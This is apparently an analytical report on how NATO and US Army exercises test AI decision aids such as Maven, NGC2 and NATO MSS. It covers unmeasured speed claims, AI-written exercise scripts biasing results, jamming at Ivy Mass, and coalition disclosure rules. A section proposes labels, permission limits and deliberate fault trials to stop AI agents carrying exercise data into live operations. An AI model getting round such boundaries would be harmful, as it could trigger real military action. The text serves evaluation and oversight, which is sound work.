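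Even less is public about the III Armored Corps trial that the US Army reported on 20 October 2026. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) notes that the corps tested emerging AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. It is also unclear how much experience the corps has with Maven. DVIDS's *III Armored Corps concludes Warfighter 25-4, assuring readiness, allied strength* describes a tool called MAVEN as relatively new to the corps' staff in 2025, but expands the name as "Multi-Agent Virtual Environment", so the tool may have been different software, or the reporter may have made a mistake.

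France has built Arcadia, an alternative to Palantir's Maven, with companies including Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus, partly out of concern about relying on foreign software. The French Army has also developed Berthier, a language model for staff officers. France planned to try Arcadia with allies at NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. In *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, Ruitenberg (2026) reports that before the trial General Patrick Justel, the French Army's deputy chief of staff, said Arcadia was designed for NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards and Maven had not integrated their requirements. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the principles of those standards and was working towards certification.

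An interoperability exercise is a good place to settle such a dispute because message exchange is easy to check. Ruitenberg wrote before the exercise, and no scores from it appear to be public. Even a perfect score would show only that Arcadia exchanges data properly. Berthier's advice to staff officers would need a separate test.

### What the organisers measured

| Exercise | Reported use of AI | Published figures | Benefits claimed without figures |
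|---|---|---|---|
| STEADFAST DUEL 2025 | NATO MSS; an experiment with language models | Over 7,000 people, 16 training audiences | Progress towards a digital, multi-domain alliance |
| Warfighter 26-03, early 2026 | Maven for the operating picture and targeting | None on AI | Faster and better decisions |
| STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 | NATO MSS for staff work, scripting and enemy responses | About 8,000 people, nearly 550 MSS users at the Joint Warfare Centre | Better awareness and a better decision cycle |
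| French trial, June 2026 | Arcadia, planned | None | Compliance with NATO networking standards |
| STEADFAST DUEL 2026 | NATO MSS for sharing information | About 8,000 people | A common operating picture |
| Avenger Triad 26 | None described | 4,000 people, over 2.2 million simulated forces | Faster decisions |
| III Armored Corps, October 2026 | Emerging planning tools | None | None |

All these figures measure the size of an exercise or the number of users. The organisers have not published an error rate, a decision time or a comparison with a staff working without the aid. They also have not reported degrading, deceiving or switching off the aid in any of these exercises. They may have done so and classified the results, because the results could show an enemy what confuses NATO's software. In that case, outsiders still have no published evidence that would justify more confidence in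 the aid.

Some measurements would have required little effort. Evaluators could have compared the common operating picture with the simulation every hour and recorded the share of units shown, the position errors and the delay. Switching MSS off for one eight-hour shift would have taken up about 5% of a week-long exercise that runs day and night. The staff would have learned whether they could work without MSS, and the evaluators would have had a rough comparison of work with and without it.

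A later NATO wargame, which was not a formal exercise, did give a time for one staff task. In November 2026, officers, companies and academics at Oxford Brookes University connected AI agents to MSS and played a crisis in the High North. Captain Justin Cobb told Forces News (*Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression*) that the software wrote a six-page warning order, which alerts units to a coming task, in 45 seconds. He estimated that this had saved him two days on formatting and language alone. The 45 seconds exclude the time needed to check the order. David said that engineers had built one of the workflows overnight, so nobody could have tested it much before officers used it.

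### When the same platform writes the test

Exercise controllers and the headquarters they are testing both use MSS. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes two tools that NATO developed for controllers under the Joint Warfare Centre's oversight. The Exercise Content Creation Operations Hub drafts a storyline and a set of injects, which planners can edit, save and reuse. During play, the Opponent Operations Hub proposes enemy responses to allied actions. General Ruprecht von Butler, the Centre's commander, said his staff tested MSS's automated scripting and enemy responses in STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026.

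NATO has good reasons to automate this work. Scripting is among the most labour-intensive parts of exercise design, and NATO Allied Command Transformation expects automation to give experts more time for realism and learning objectives. The command also wants exercises to be less predictable. A list of plausible moves can help an enemy cell keep up with the players instead of taking half a day to work out its response. The scale of Avenger Triad also explains why organisers want help. At the 2025 ratio of controllers to simulated soldiers, the 2.2 million simulated forces of 2026 would need nearly 8,900 controllers, over twice the number of people in the whole exercise, though the two years' counts of simulated forces may not cover the same things.

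Laboratory evidence also gives NATO's case some support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI work better together when creating something than when choosing between fixed options, and drafting an inject is creative work. Planners also still control the design, and a poor inject harms nobody at the drafting stage.

The difficulty arises when someone uses the exercise as evidence about MSS. A staff might ask the aid which route the enemy will take, while the enemy cell asks the same underlying model which route to choose. Suppose that human enemy commanders working without the software pick the route the aid ranks first 30% of the time. If the enemy cell adopts the software's proposal in half of all cases and chooses unaided in the rest, and the proposal matches the aid's first-ranked route 80% of the time, the aid's prediction will be right in 55% of cases. Even with no cheating,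 the aid would look nearly twice as good at predicting the enemy as it really is.

The format of the injects could also help the aid. Reports written inside MSS may have consistent unit names and tidy fields, whereas real patrols misspell village names and send wrong grid references. Access to exercise documents is another risk. In a trial during LOYAL LEDA 2026, a small team gave an AI agent the exercise's reference documents so that it could generate events for the unscripted phase. If a staff officer's query could reach such documents, the aid might answer from the script, and everyone would mistake this for foresight.

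A model can write 200 injects in an afternoon, but if they come from only a few prompts, they will amount to far fewer than 200 effective trials, because injects from the same prompt tend to be similar.

The Joint Warfare Centre and its sister training centre in Poland have drawn up possible measures for comparing the new tools with current methods. They include how long it takes to write a script, how many versions planners can produce, how long the enemy takes to respond, how heavy the controllers' workload is and how often planners reuse material. Experts will also judge whether injects are relevant and enemy actions credible. These measures could help show whether the tools help controllers, but not whether AI-written scripts make the decision aid look better than it is. Reusing material could make that problem worse, because staffs may remember an old inject and developers may have tuned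 the aid on it.

NATO Allied Command Transformation planned to test a first working version in STEADFAST DUEL 2026. Multinational staff used an AI-enabled environment to develop exercise material at a scripting event in September, but NATO has not published results from the exercise.

NATO could keep the tools and still make the test independent. For the part of an exercise that tests MSS, a separate team could write the injects by hand or with a different model, and human officers could choose the enemy's moves. The organisers would keep the script where the aid cannot retrieve it, and could include an invented place name as a check. If that name appeared in the aid's answers to the staff, the organisers would know that the script had leaked to it. People outside the Joint Warfare Centre, Task Force Maven and Palantir would score the results.

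Evaluators could also measure the effect by mixing human-written and AI-written injects at random, without telling the staff which was which. If the aid handled 90% of the AI-written injects correctly but only 80% of the human-written ones, about 200 independent injects of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for most single exercises, but NATO holds these exercises every year and could pool the results, provided it kept the aid's version constant or recorded the changes.

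One model can repeat the same mistake in every storyline, while planners from a dozen countries at least make different mistakes. Human scripts were never independent either, because planners know the headquarters they are testing, use the same doctrine and may spare a general embarrassment. That is a reason to prefer outside scriptwriters in any case.

### When exercise data enter live systems

On 9 November 1979, US air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Someone had mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. Eurasia Review, citing a US diplomatic account from the time, reports that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear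 weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

The checks worked because people could compare the warning with something outside the recording. AI aids could make that comparison harder. In a hypothetical example from Eurasia Review, controllers insert a fictional missile strike into an exercise. One AI assistant summarises it, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer may mistake three matching reports for independent confirmation, although all three come from one invented event.

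The risk matters for NATO MSS because the alliance uses the system for both exercises and operations. David described the June accreditation as authority to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". STEADFAST exercises also rehearse real defence plans, so a fictional report can contain real units, real bases and plausible movements. David's team intends to connect NATO's system to the Maven systems of several member states, which would let a mislabelled report reach more systems. NATO may well keep exercise data in a separate part of the system, but it has not described how in its announcements.

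Eurasia Review's first proposed remedy is to label every fictional event as exercise data and keep that label through summaries, exports and transfers between national systems. No system would treat a report of uncertain origin as verified. NATO MSS can already do something similar. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, told SIGNAL Media in *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that if a nation marks an image "not for targeting", his team can attach a tag that keeps it out of the targeting workflow. An "exercise only" tag could work the same way.

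A label marking exercise material is easier to preserve on an image than on a fact. When a language model reads ten reports and writes a new paragraph, the paragraph carries the label only if the surrounding software copies it across. The safest rule would be to mark the whole paragraph as exercise material if any of the ten reports was. But during an exercise, a genuine warning mixed with fictional reports could then get the same label, and the duty officer could ignore it. Systems would need to flag mixed sources to a person instead of silently hiding them.

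Permissions also need limits. Eurasia Review recommends that AI agents used for training have no default authority over operational tasks. When an exercise needs real aircraft, ships or radios, the permission would name the approved effects, the responsible authority and the expiry time. Having the receiving system refuse unauthorized commands is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model that "this is only an exercise", because the refusal doesn't depend on the model, which may misread the instruction or lose it in a long conversation.

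Deliberate fault trials would show whether labels and permissions work. Controllers would strip the label from a report, replay an old briefing, insert contradictory reports or send a simulated order towards a protected live service. They would record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether other agents carried on after the first one stopped, and how long it took to regain control. Testers could check the parts that rely on software thoroughly and quickly. They could send 3,000 varied, mislabelled reports to a filter overnight, and if it stopped all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.1% for faults of those kinds. Testing the duty officers would take far longer, because controllers would have to spread out the false reports, as with seeded errors.

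Such controls could make an exercise slower and more artificial. To avoid this, Eurasia Review proposes leaving the simulated war as demanding as the organisers like and restricting only what its outputs can trigger outside the exercise. NATO's AI strategy already calls for traceability, but it does not require this kind of test. Neither NATO's announcement of STEADFAST DUEL 2026 nor the Army's account of the III Armored Corps trial reported an AI-caused breach of the boundary between exercise and operations, or a deliberate attempt to cause one.

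## Field exercises with troops, jamming and an opposing force

In a field exercise, a decision aid has to work despite heat, hills, failing radios and an opposing force trying to disrupt it. The exercise also gives drones real vehicles to film, which V Corps probably lacked when it used Maven in a simulated war.

### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The US Army's largest field trial of NGC2 so far, Project Convergence Capstone 6, ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. The 4th Infantry Division commanded its forces with NGC2, and contingents from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand fought within the division. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026) reports 9,700 soldiers, compared with about 4,000 in an ordinary rotation at one of the Army's combat training centres. Officials considered the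 event an experiment rather than a true rotation.

Their opponent was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, known as Blackhorse, which is based at Fort Irwin and plays the enemy against an American brigade every month. Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British reconnaissance and strike brigade, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* that a trained enemy free to act made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation.

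Part of the exercise was still simulated. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes a team of more than 100 people who represented neighbouring divisions and parts of III Armored Corps. Their computers sent NGC2 the messages those units would have sent, and the team could raise or lower the volume of traffic. The team could not yet simulate degraded networks in as much detail as it wanted. Its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, hoped to have a better model by the next experiment.

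More than 100 assessors collected data on the ground. An officer quoted in DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* said the event let the Army evaluate how quickly data moved and how that helped commanders coordinate their forces. Passing data faster does not ensure that a division strikes the right target.

The choice of equipment also affects the results. David Meyer's office identifies the gaps that largely determine which technologies take part. He says in DVIDS's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* that the first question about a new sensor is now whether it can connect to NGC2. That makes sense for an army that wants one network, but the roughly 90 technologies in the desert probably connected to NGC2 more easily than equipment that other divisions or allies already own.

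### What failed and what held

Temperatures reached 50.5°C. Lithium-ion batteries in drones and robots performed poorly, one drone malfunctioned in an early test, and some of NGC2's hardware overheated. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that soldiers kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), by a DefenseScoop reporter who spent four days at the exercise, found that equipment had connection problems fairly often and that some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed.

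Other parts worked. Troops told DefenseScoop that they found real-time location tracking and some AI applications useful. A Shadow drone kept its connection while the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies.

| Finding at Capstone 6 | Part of the system | Bearing on NGC2 as a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries struggled and a drone malfunctioned | Drones and robots | Indirect: the aid may receive fewer sensor reports |
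| Hardware overheated and connections dropped | Radios, antennas and computers | Indirect: the aid may be unavailable or out of date |
| A Shadow drone kept its link under jamming | One aircraft's radio link | Very little |
| Soldiers valued location tracking | Data and display | Direct, but based on opinion |
| Some applications lacked data | Data and applications | Direct: people were deciding with an incomplete picture |
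| Soldiers found certain AI applications useful | Applications | Direct, but based on opinion, with no error rate |

The Army has published almost nothing else about the quality of the advice. In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), Ellis said the shared display worked well because the division could see where its own soldiers were and where "we perceived the enemy to be". Friendly units can report their own positions, so the display should show them correctly as long as the radios work. An AI aid is much more likely to mislead a commander about the enemy's position, which is inferred from sensors and reports.

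At Fort Irwin, the opposing force used advanced instrumentation, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. If the instruments tracked the force's vehicles, evaluators could check the division's display against the vehicles' tracked positions, as NATO's evaluators could have done with simulated units. The Army has not published such a comparison.

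Evaluators also need to know what data the aid had when it made each recommendation. If an antenna overheats and a reconnaissance platoon's reports stop arriving, the aid may keep using the platoon's last sighting of the enemy and recommend a strike on an empty hillside. Without a log of the inputs, people could blame the software for a radio fault, or excuse bad software because the radios were unreliable.

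### The exercises that led to Fort Irwin

The 4th Infantry Division began its trials with Ivy Sting 1, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, from 14 to 18 September 2025. According to the U.S. Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’*, the exercise concentrated on artillery and other fire missions because they also draw on intelligence, airspace management and logistics.

Nine days before the exercise started, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed a memo on the prototype's security. The memo found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes and governance", according to ExecutiveGov. It warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that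 no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

These faults affect the aid's reliability as well as secrecy. An intruder who can change the data unnoticed can change the recommendations. And if the system doesn't record users' actions, evaluators can't tell which recommendations users accepted. An Army official says in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that by August 2026 every application was going through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. The Army does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders can't confirm that the faults are gone.

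At Ivy Sting 5, early in 2026, the division went from firing one networked artillery system to firing six (Defense One, 2026). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarises an Army test command report on an Ivy Sting event in January and February, probably the same one. The testers saw advances in AI applications and successful data-sharing with multinational partners. They also judged the communications links resilient and effective, though the links were "not stressed to the fullest capacity". The summary contains no error rates or decision times.

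The 25th Infantry Division tested a second version of NGC2, led by Lockheed Martin. During the Balikatan exercise in May 2026, this version connected sensors, artillery and airspace management across Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines, according to DVIDS (2026). The two divisions used different software and hardware in different terrain, so if one had done better, nobody could have said which difference was responsible. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, as DefenseScoop (2026) reports. Capstone 6, the final test of the prototype, was a month later, so it could not have informed the choice.

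### Jamming at Ivy Mass

The most detailed public account of NGC2 under attack is Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*, whose reporter accompanied the red team at Ivy Mass, the division's rehearsal in Colorado in May 2026. The Army used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams, who looked for gaps in the network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords. Controllers did not white card any of the effects. Domestic restrictions ruled out real GPS jamming, so other devices reproduced its effects.

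One of the Army's tools was an emulator that engineers fit into the cable of a vehicle's communications system to interrupt satellite or mobile-phone links without transmitting anything. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, calls the resulting conditions repeatable. Unlike a white card, the emulator actually cuts off the decision aid's data. But because it transmits nothing, soldiers who check for a jammer with direction-finding equipment would find none, and could learn to blame their own equipment.

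The opposing force was more successful when it degraded communications slightly than when it cut them off. Soldiers who knew they were being jammed turned on their sensing equipment and responded, but when the network was merely slow, they assumed a fault and spent their time troubleshooting. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said the soldiers' doubt was more useful to him than a complete shutdown, because the longer an outage lasts, the more ways a brigade finds to work around it.

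Partial jamming could be especially harmful to a decision aid. Staff can see that the picture is out of date if every feed stops, but if a third of the reports go missing, the display still updates and the aid still gives advice. An area with no reports may then look like an area with no enemy. A safer display would show the age of each report and mark areas where reports had stopped.

Developers are working on algorithms for NGC2 that would tell users whether a link has failed or someone is jamming it. Testers would have to measure both false jamming alerts, which could make a unit move for no reason, and false reports of equipment faults, which would prolong the confusion that Brasher exploited.

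Ivy Mass also had goals that bear directly on decisions. In *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, Bailey and Walker (2026) list two of these goals, a shorter average time from sensor to decision and a lower mental load on soldiers. They also say that commanders made more use of AI for target recognition, supply forecasts and mission planning, but they report no measurements of any of these. The only figure Feeney gives is a rise in reports of overcoming interference, from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. That could reflect heavier jamming, more alert soldiers or both, and it doesn't show how well the division made decisions.

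The Army says the network itself proved hard to disrupt. *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*, a news digest from Briefly, reports that during an exercise at Fort Carson, NGC2 rerouted its traffic so well that the Army had to disable some features to test it properly. If the digest is accurate, this is encouraging evidence about the network. However, soldiers will use NGC2 with those features on, so the Army should report results both with and without them.

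### Why a free enemy is a stronger test

The same decision aid could look 95% reliable in a scripted exercise and fail most of the time against an opposing force that is free to repeat whatever works. Suppose the aid misreads 5% of the ways an enemy might arrange its vehicles. If a scriptwriter picks 100 arrangements at random, the aid will fail about five times. An opponent who also starts at random, but repeats the first arrangement that fools the aid, would cause about 81 failures in 100 attempts, on average. This assumes that the opponent can tell when the trick has worked and that the side using the aid doesn't notice.

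Free play also tests whether the staff notice a change. In a scripted exercise, officers can often guess that an inject is coming because the scenario needs one. Against Blackhorse, a quiet morning might mean that the enemy is resting or that the sensors have missed it.

Nobody can run the same battle twice, which makes results hard to compare. At Ivy Mass, the opposing force was one of the 4th Infantry Division's own battalions, and Brasher acknowledged that it was only moderately more experienced than the troops it faced. At Capstone 6, the division faced a professional opposing force in different terrain and greater heat, with more soldiers. If the staff found the enemy more slowly in July than in May, the cause could be any of these differences or a change in the software. The results also depend partly on the skill of an enemy that is free to choose its own actions, so a good opposing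 commander can make a useful aid appear ineffective.

An opposing force that chooses its own actions may also fail to produce the cases that evaluators most want to see. Blackhorse had no particular reason to send refugees towards a bridge, and if jamming the radios was enough to win, it had no reason to build decoys. Scripted events are better for such cases and for seeded errors, because each staff can face the same ones.

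Organisers can combine the two methods by letting the opposing force look for weaknesses for several days, recording the tricks that work, and scripting them for tests of other staffs and later versions of the software. An emulator could repeat the same pattern of lost messages in each test. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directed the red cell at Ivy Mass, wants units to train this way at their home bases instead of waiting to visit a training centre.

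Replaying recorded data works better for testing vehicle detectors than for testing planning aids. Testers can run a new version of a detector on the drone footage from July and compare its results directly with the old version's. But if a planning aid recommends a different attack, the replay can't show how the enemy would have reacted, so someone still has to play the enemy.

### From one division to eleven

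On 29 July, the day Capstone 6 ended, the Army announced that it was ready to scale NGC2 (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The assessors could hardly have finished analysing ten days of data by then. In the same announcement, Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized", and the Army said NGC2 shortened the process of finding and striking targets but did not say by how much. By 21 September, III Armored Corps was receiving a basic version (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

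GAO published its audit between those two dates, on 20 August. It credited the Army with collecting users' feedback and adjusting the equipment in response, but found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule beyond 2027 nor an estimate of the lifetime cost. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Officials put the cost of the 4th Infantry Division's full system at over $1 billion, and their estimate of yearly spending assumes two new units a year. At that pace, the Army would add 12 units from 2027 to 2032, bringing the total to 13 with the 4th Infantry Division, two short of the goal.

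GAO recommended that the Army produce a cost estimate and a schedule that names the units, and the Pentagon agreed. In December 2025, a draft congressional defence bill would have withheld half of the system's development funds until the Army reported on its funding plans, according to The Washington Times (2025).

GAO did not assess whether NGC2 gives good advice. According to GAO's figures, the Army asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, and only 11% of it was for the data and application layers, which contain the decision aids. Most of the rest was for radios, satellite links and computers, which could all work well while the aids remained untested.

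One division is a very small sample. If each division counts as a single trial, the clean-trial formula used earlier gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate after one success. That bound is too pessimistic because engineers understand why many of the parts work. A database that merges reports correctly in Colorado should do so in Washington state if the reports have the same format. Joe Welch, the Army official responsible for buying command systems, likewise told DefenseScoop that supplying data and applications to higher headquarters is more straightforward than supplying radios and computers to small units.

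Decision aids also depend on the people and data around them, and the 4th Infantry Division had unusual advantages. It spent ten months on the prototype, and one of its staff officers praised the chance to fix problems side by side with industry teams. The Washington Times (2026) reported that soldiers would run the system largely on their own at Ivy Mass, but it did not report how much help they received. Officials expect later units to adopt NGC2 faster than the first two divisions did, so those units may get less practice and help.

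Location also matters, because the 4th Infantry Division's largest tests took place in dry, open country, whereas I Corps, one of the next units to receive NGC2, would operate across the Pacific. The Army could give I Corps a set of test problems before anyone adapts the software for the corps, then compare its scores with the division's on the same problems. Much lower scores for I Corps would show that the division's results depended on its own preparation.

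### "Three minutes" at African Lion

African Lion 2026 was a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations. Staff used Maven in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. Military and industry sources told CBS News (2026) that the operators questioned the system in plain English through Anthropic's Claude language model. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS that one decision in the exercise took three minutes but "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier.

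Taken literally, the claim means the decision was 40 to 60 times faster, but the baseline is one officer's estimate of how long an earlier staff might have needed. CBS reports no timed run of the old method and doesn't say what the decision involved or when timing began. Three minutes would be far more impressive if counted from the first sensor report than from a finished target file.

The stakes were lower than in a war, and some of the two or three hours previously needed may have been spent on checks that matter more in combat, such as a second look by a drone or a call to a legal adviser. CBS gives no accuracy figure, and the claim covers a single decision, possibly chosen because it went well. More than a dozen companies were at the exercise, showing products and competing for contracts.

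The claim may still be roughly true, because software can remove nearly all of the "swivel chair" retyping. To measure the gain, organisers could give two similar staffs the same 20 targets, including some decoys or civilian vehicles, and publish the times and the number of wrong strikes.

### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

The second well-known claim, which is about staff numbers as much as speed, comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003.

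This baseline is a real organisation, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. The staff of 2003 had to answer for real deaths, cope with the confusion of war and keep going for weeks. Over the next 19 years, armed forces also gained better networks, more drones and more precise weapons, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

The two headcounts may also not be comparable. If the 2,000 were a whole organisation and the 20 were one shift, round-the-clock work in three shifts would take 60 people, and the reduction in staff would fall from a hundredfold to about 33-fold. Counting the engineers who maintain the software and the analysts who prepare its data elsewhere would shrink it further. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give no error rate for either team, so their comparison does not show that the 20 chose targets as accurately as the 2,000.

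Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also use the ratio as a benchmark, looking for savings of the same size in ammunition resupply and air mission planning from tools that do not yet exist. They acknowledge that much of the necessary data is in slides and spreadsheets held by small units, and they think getting access to it will be harder than writing the software. Media reports that Maven helped sustain the pace of US strikes in the 2026 Iran campaign do not confirm the ratio, because a high pace does not show that the staff was small.

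The corps improved over time. Its first Maven experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and the 20 people in 2022 had the benefit of two years of development. A headquarters that receives the finished software without that practice should expect a smaller saving.

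## What changes when several nations share one decision aid

A headquarters that receives a finished decision aid may well be multinational, and the software must then follow several governments' rules about who may read a report and who may attack a target. Allies struggled to work together long before AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) cites secure radios that cannot communicate with foreign models and fuel nozzles that don't fit.

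In CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, Probasco, Mayo and Kahn ask whether AI decision aids can ease this friction. With Maven as their main example, they examine four uses: building a common operating picture, supporting coalition targeting, speeding up foreign disclosure and bridging language differences. They find advantages in all four and conclude that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Case studies can show how an aid helps a coalition and what hinders its use, but not how often its output is right. The conclusion about obstacles therefore depends on the software working well enough, which published results from allied exercises have not yet shown.

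### Four uses in a coalition

To build a common operating picture for a coalition, the software must match reports from different nations that describe the same object. If it fails to match them, one tank company spotted by three allies will appear as three. The software then shows each user the entries their nation is allowed to see. Within US forces, Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" IT systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in Defense One. Having fewer systems should reduce retyping, but allies' reports may still conflict.

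In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a hypothetical case in which two allies each train a model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities, and then send a NATO commander contradictory reports. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and with how much confidence. He wants allies to agree on how they train and document their models, how they attribute the results, and which confidence levels are good enough for which purposes. He also said that commercial satellite data mostly enters NATO's intelligence systems through exceptions and workarounds.

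In coalition targeting, an aid can attach each nation's caveats to a target nomination and show whose aircraft may carry out the attack. CSET reports that staffs have tracked these caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". War Room, a US Army War College publication, describes similar spreadsheets for special operations partners and warns that the spreadsheets can't predict how a partner's political caveats will appear in a crisis.

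Software can find a written caveat faster than an officer scrolling through a spreadsheet, but it helps much less if a government hasn't written the caveat down, or interprets it differently once a strike becomes controversial. "Consult the capital about politically sensitive targets" is harder to encode than "Our aircraft may not cross the river", because someone has to decide which targets are sensitive. Global Security Review argues that allies still lack a clear statement of each country's rules on who may authorise an engagement. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree now on which targeting judgements should remain human. Otherwise, the people who configure the software may make that choice for them.

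In foreign disclosure, a government decides which information it will release to which ally. An analyst marks a report with the countries that may read it. If another ally needs the report, a disclosure officer checks the guidance, removes details that would expose the source, and releases the rest. An aid can look up the guidance and propose markings and deletions for the officer to approve. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among Maven's baseline capabilities, citing Palantir's documentation.

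A disclosure aid can release too much or too little, and evaluators will notice the first error much more easily. If the aid leaves a protected detail in 20 of 1,000 proposed releases and the officer catches half, ten secrets reach people who should not have them, and someone may eventually trace the leak. But an ally rarely complains about a useful report it never knew existed, so evaluators must also check a sample of what the aid withheld. They need to check combinations of documents as well, because two reports that are harmless alone may together reveal where a satellite was at a particular time.

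CSET reports that language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field, so translation matters even though it may look like the easiest of the four uses. The US Army's Western Hemisphere Institute for Security Cooperation teaches an 11-month staff course in Spanish to officers from a dozen countries. Translating the course used to take a year. With software from LILT, it took a few weeks, according to PR Newswire's *CDAO Foreign Language AI Initiative Delivers Real-World Impact*. Staff liked being able to teach the software military terms such as "fires", which ordinary tools often translate as literal fires.

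This is a promotional account, and a school has time to correct a bad sentence before anyone acts on it, while a battlefield order may get no such review. If a fluent translation turns "suppress" (stop the enemy from firing for a while) into "destroy", the reader has no reason to suspect a mistake. Exercise organisers could test for this by giving officers the same order in different languages, having them draw the plan on a map, and comparing the maps. Even a correct translation may not be enough, because two allies could both call an aid "validated" and mean different tests. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) argue that services, agencies and countries need a common way to talk about military AI.

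### One recommendation, three pictures

Suppose the headquarters in the river case has staff from three allies, A, B and C. The aid identifies six vehicles beside the bridge as an artillery battery and recommends an air strike. The aid has three sources, and the countries that own them have set different release rules.

| | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone film of the vehicles (owned by A) | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it |
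| Radio intercept linking them to an artillery unit (owned by B) | Sees it | Sees it | Does not see it |
| Patrol report of families sheltering nearby (owned by C) | Does not see it | Sees it | Sees it |
| National caveat | None that applies | The capital must approve any strike that may harm civilians | Its aircraft may not strike across the river |
| Decision from what it sees | Strike now | Ask the capital | Refuse: unidentified vehicles near civilians |
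| Decision with all three sources | Wait and look for a safer option | Ask the capital | Refuse: artillery, but across the river |

The software has followed every rule, yet Nation A is ready to bomb a target beside sheltering families. A's display looks complete because an area where nobody has seen civilians looks the same as one where someone has seen them but is not allowed to say so. A label such as "further information exists" would warn A, but it would also reveal that another ally has a source near the bridge.

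The aid's confidence score creates another problem. Suppose the aid is 90% confident when it uses all three sources. If it shows 90% to everyone, C gets a number it can't check. If it recalculates the score from what each nation may see, the three staffs get different numbers for the same target and may waste time arguing about the software.

Evaluators who record only the final decisions will miss most of this. C refuses the strike with or without the intercept, so its refusal does not show that it misunderstood the target. Evaluators should log what information the aid held, what it showed each nation and when, what each staff believed about the target, and which caveat each staff applied. Asking each staff for its factual judgement before its decision helps evaluators distinguish differences in information from differences in national policy.

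Organisers could then give the complete file to a second group of officers from each nation. Using the same officers again would require fewer people, but people tend to stick to their first answers. If the staffs disagreed on 14 of 40 recommendations under the release rules and the second groups disagreed on 6, withheld information would be the likely cause of about eight disagreements. Chance or differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, so organisers would want to repeat the comparison.

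Agreement also needs checking. A and B both believe the vehicles are artillery, but they have read the same intercept, so a commander should not count their views as two confirmations. If C had no seat at the headquarters and B had not received the patrol report, everyone present might have approved the strike. Reviewers could see from a log of what the aid held that the report was missing, even though nobody disagreed.

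### Putting the secrets back

Exercises with allies often relax classification rules, which removes delays in sharing information. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* describes one example, the Air Force's unclassified sprint with British and Canadian operators. Organisers of larger exercises can get the same effect by writing a scenario that every participant may read. This protects real secrets and keeps training from stalling while someone waits for approval.

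In an exercise without release rules, disclosure officers have almost nothing to do, and every staff sees the same picture. The measured speeds also leave out the time allies need to release their sources. If an aid prepares a target file in three minutes and an ally needs 40 minutes to release one of its sources, the coalition takes 43 minutes, but the measured time would be three minutes.

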